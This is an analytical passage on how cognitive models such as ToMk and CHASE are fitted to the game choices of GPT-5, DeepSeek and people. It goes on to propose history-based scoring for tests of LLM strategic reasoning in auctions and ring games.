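To find out how the players adapted, the researchers fitted cognitive models to their choices. These are small programs that use the earlier rounds to give the probability of each next move. One candidate simulates a player that learns which moves have scored well. Another, called fictitious play, simulates a player that estimates how often the opponent makes each move and responds to those frequencies. In the ToMk model, the player reasons through several layers of belief about what the opponent is likely to do. In the CHASE model, the player keeps a running estimate of the opponent's level of reasoning and chooses its own level to suit.

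Fitting means adjusting a candidate's settings until it gives the observed choices the highest probability. The usual measure is

log-likelihood = sum over rounds of log P(choice made | rounds so far),

with a penalty for candidates that have more adjustable settings. After the penalty, ToMk described GPT-5 best, and CHASE described people and ordinary DeepSeek best. Fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best when the prompt asked for a prediction.

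The result for GPT-5 depends on the penalty. Without it, CHASE and ToMk fitted GPT-5's choices equally well. The researchers then used CHASE to estimate GPT-5's depth of play, because only CHASE gives an estimate for every round. They kept only the rounds in which CHASE gave one level a probability above one half, which excluded 45 percent of rounds across the groups. In the remaining rounds, GPT-5 most often played one level above its opponent, whether the opponent was level 0, 1 or 2. People and DeepSeek did so clearly only against level 0.

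If these estimates capture what makes a player successful, players who adapt correctly more often should also score more. For GPT-5, the correlation was weak, at 0.12, and not significant after correction for multiple tests. It became slightly negative when the researchers kept uncertain rounds and assigned every round its most likely level. GPT-5's runs all come from one model and differ little from each other, which makes any such correlation hard to detect.

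Model fitting can separate two strategies only if they predict different choices in the rounds actually played. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors expects a player to repeat their last move, and so plays whatever beats it. After playing rock, the player can reason that the opponent expects rock and will play paper, so scissors wins. A player who habitually switches to the move that their last one beats would also go from rock to scissors, without thinking about the opponent. The two players make identical choices in every round, so both explanations have the same likelihood. Such coincidences are common in rock-paper-scissors because it has only three actions.

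A player can adapt to different opponents without reasoning recursively or having any model of how they reason. Riemer and colleagues included a simple learning program that kept a table of what followed each pair of moves. Against a partner that copied the player's previous move in rock-paper-scissors, the program's regret was 0.22 per round, compared with 0.91 for the small reasoning model.

The best-fitting candidate may also describe the player poorly, because fitting only ranks the candidates that the researchers thought to include. A useful check is to let that candidate play the game by itself and compare its behaviour with the real player's. In the inspection game, a model that learns from rewards fitted ordinary DeepSeek best. In simulation, it chose to work in 66 percent of rounds, while DeepSeek had done so in 1.4 percent. For GPT-5, the best candidate was a model that accounts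 for how its own choices influence the opponent. Its simulations came close to how often GPT-5 worked and what it earned, but they switched between working and shirking in 43 percent of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53 percent.

The researchers say that a mechanistic explanation isn't possible with closed models like these. I would treat the fitted depth as a compact description of GPT-5's play that is useful for predicting its choices against similar opponents, not as a count of reasoning steps.

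### A sounder test from past play

The most important change is to score the answer against the records the model actually saw. If the history contains the choices h(1) to h(30), the average payoff from submitting x is

U(x) = (u(x, h(1)) + u(x, h(2)) + … + u(x, h(30))) / 30.

The evaluator calculates U for every permitted number and reports how far U for the model's answer falls below the highest value. With the sample of 19 fives, 7 sixes, 3 sevens and an eight, a bid of 7 has the highest U, a bid of 8 falls short by 0.2 and a bid of 6 falls short by 1. This is fairer than marking answers right or wrong, because several numbers often have nearly the same U. In the Nash demand example above, U is only about 0.02 lower for 11 than for 12.

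This method assumes that the 30 records fully describe how the opponent plays. A careful player might reasonably allow for actions that haven't appeared yet, so tiny losses shouldn't count against a model. Each trial should also use a new history, since repeating one sample adds little information.

The evaluator can then choose histories for which different methods give different answers. The all-pay auction distinguishes a model that replies to the most common bid (6) from one that weighs all the records (7). To check for imaginary trends, the evaluator can show the same 30 bids twice, once in random order and once sorted from lowest to highest, and state the order in the prompt each time. The best bid is the same in both cases, so a model that bids higher after the sorted list is probably following a trend that isn't there.

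A test of strategic reasoning requires a history in which the opponents respond to each other. Suppose the model joins a game of Ring 11–20 in the eighth round. The other players all chose 20 in the first round, and in each later round they all chose the best response to the previous one. Their choices were 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and 12.

| How the model uses the history | Expects next | Submits |
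|---|---|---|
| Repeats the pattern of three drops of 3 and a rise of 7 | 9 | 20 |
| Expects the last choice again | 12 | 19 |
| Treats all seven past choices as equally likely | no single number | 20 |
| Works out the neighbours' best response to 12 | 19 | 16 |

Every change in this history is a best response, so a model has good reason to expect another. The simple pattern also fits every step so far, but it fails at the next one. Two of the methods lead to 20, so the evaluator should also ask the model to predict the neighbours' next choice. This should be done with a separate copy of the model, because the question could change how the model plays.

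This question requires only two best responses, one for the neighbours and one for the model. The evaluator can require more by adding players between the records and the model. In the auction, the prompt could say that the opponent has studied the 30 bids above and will make the most profitable bid against them. The opponent then bids 7, and the model should bid 8. With another player in between, the correct bid is 9. Each added player requires another best response, and the starting point comes from a sample that the model can't have seen in training. But after the first reply, the bids again rise by 1 each time, so for longer chains I would use an unpublished ring game with wraps.
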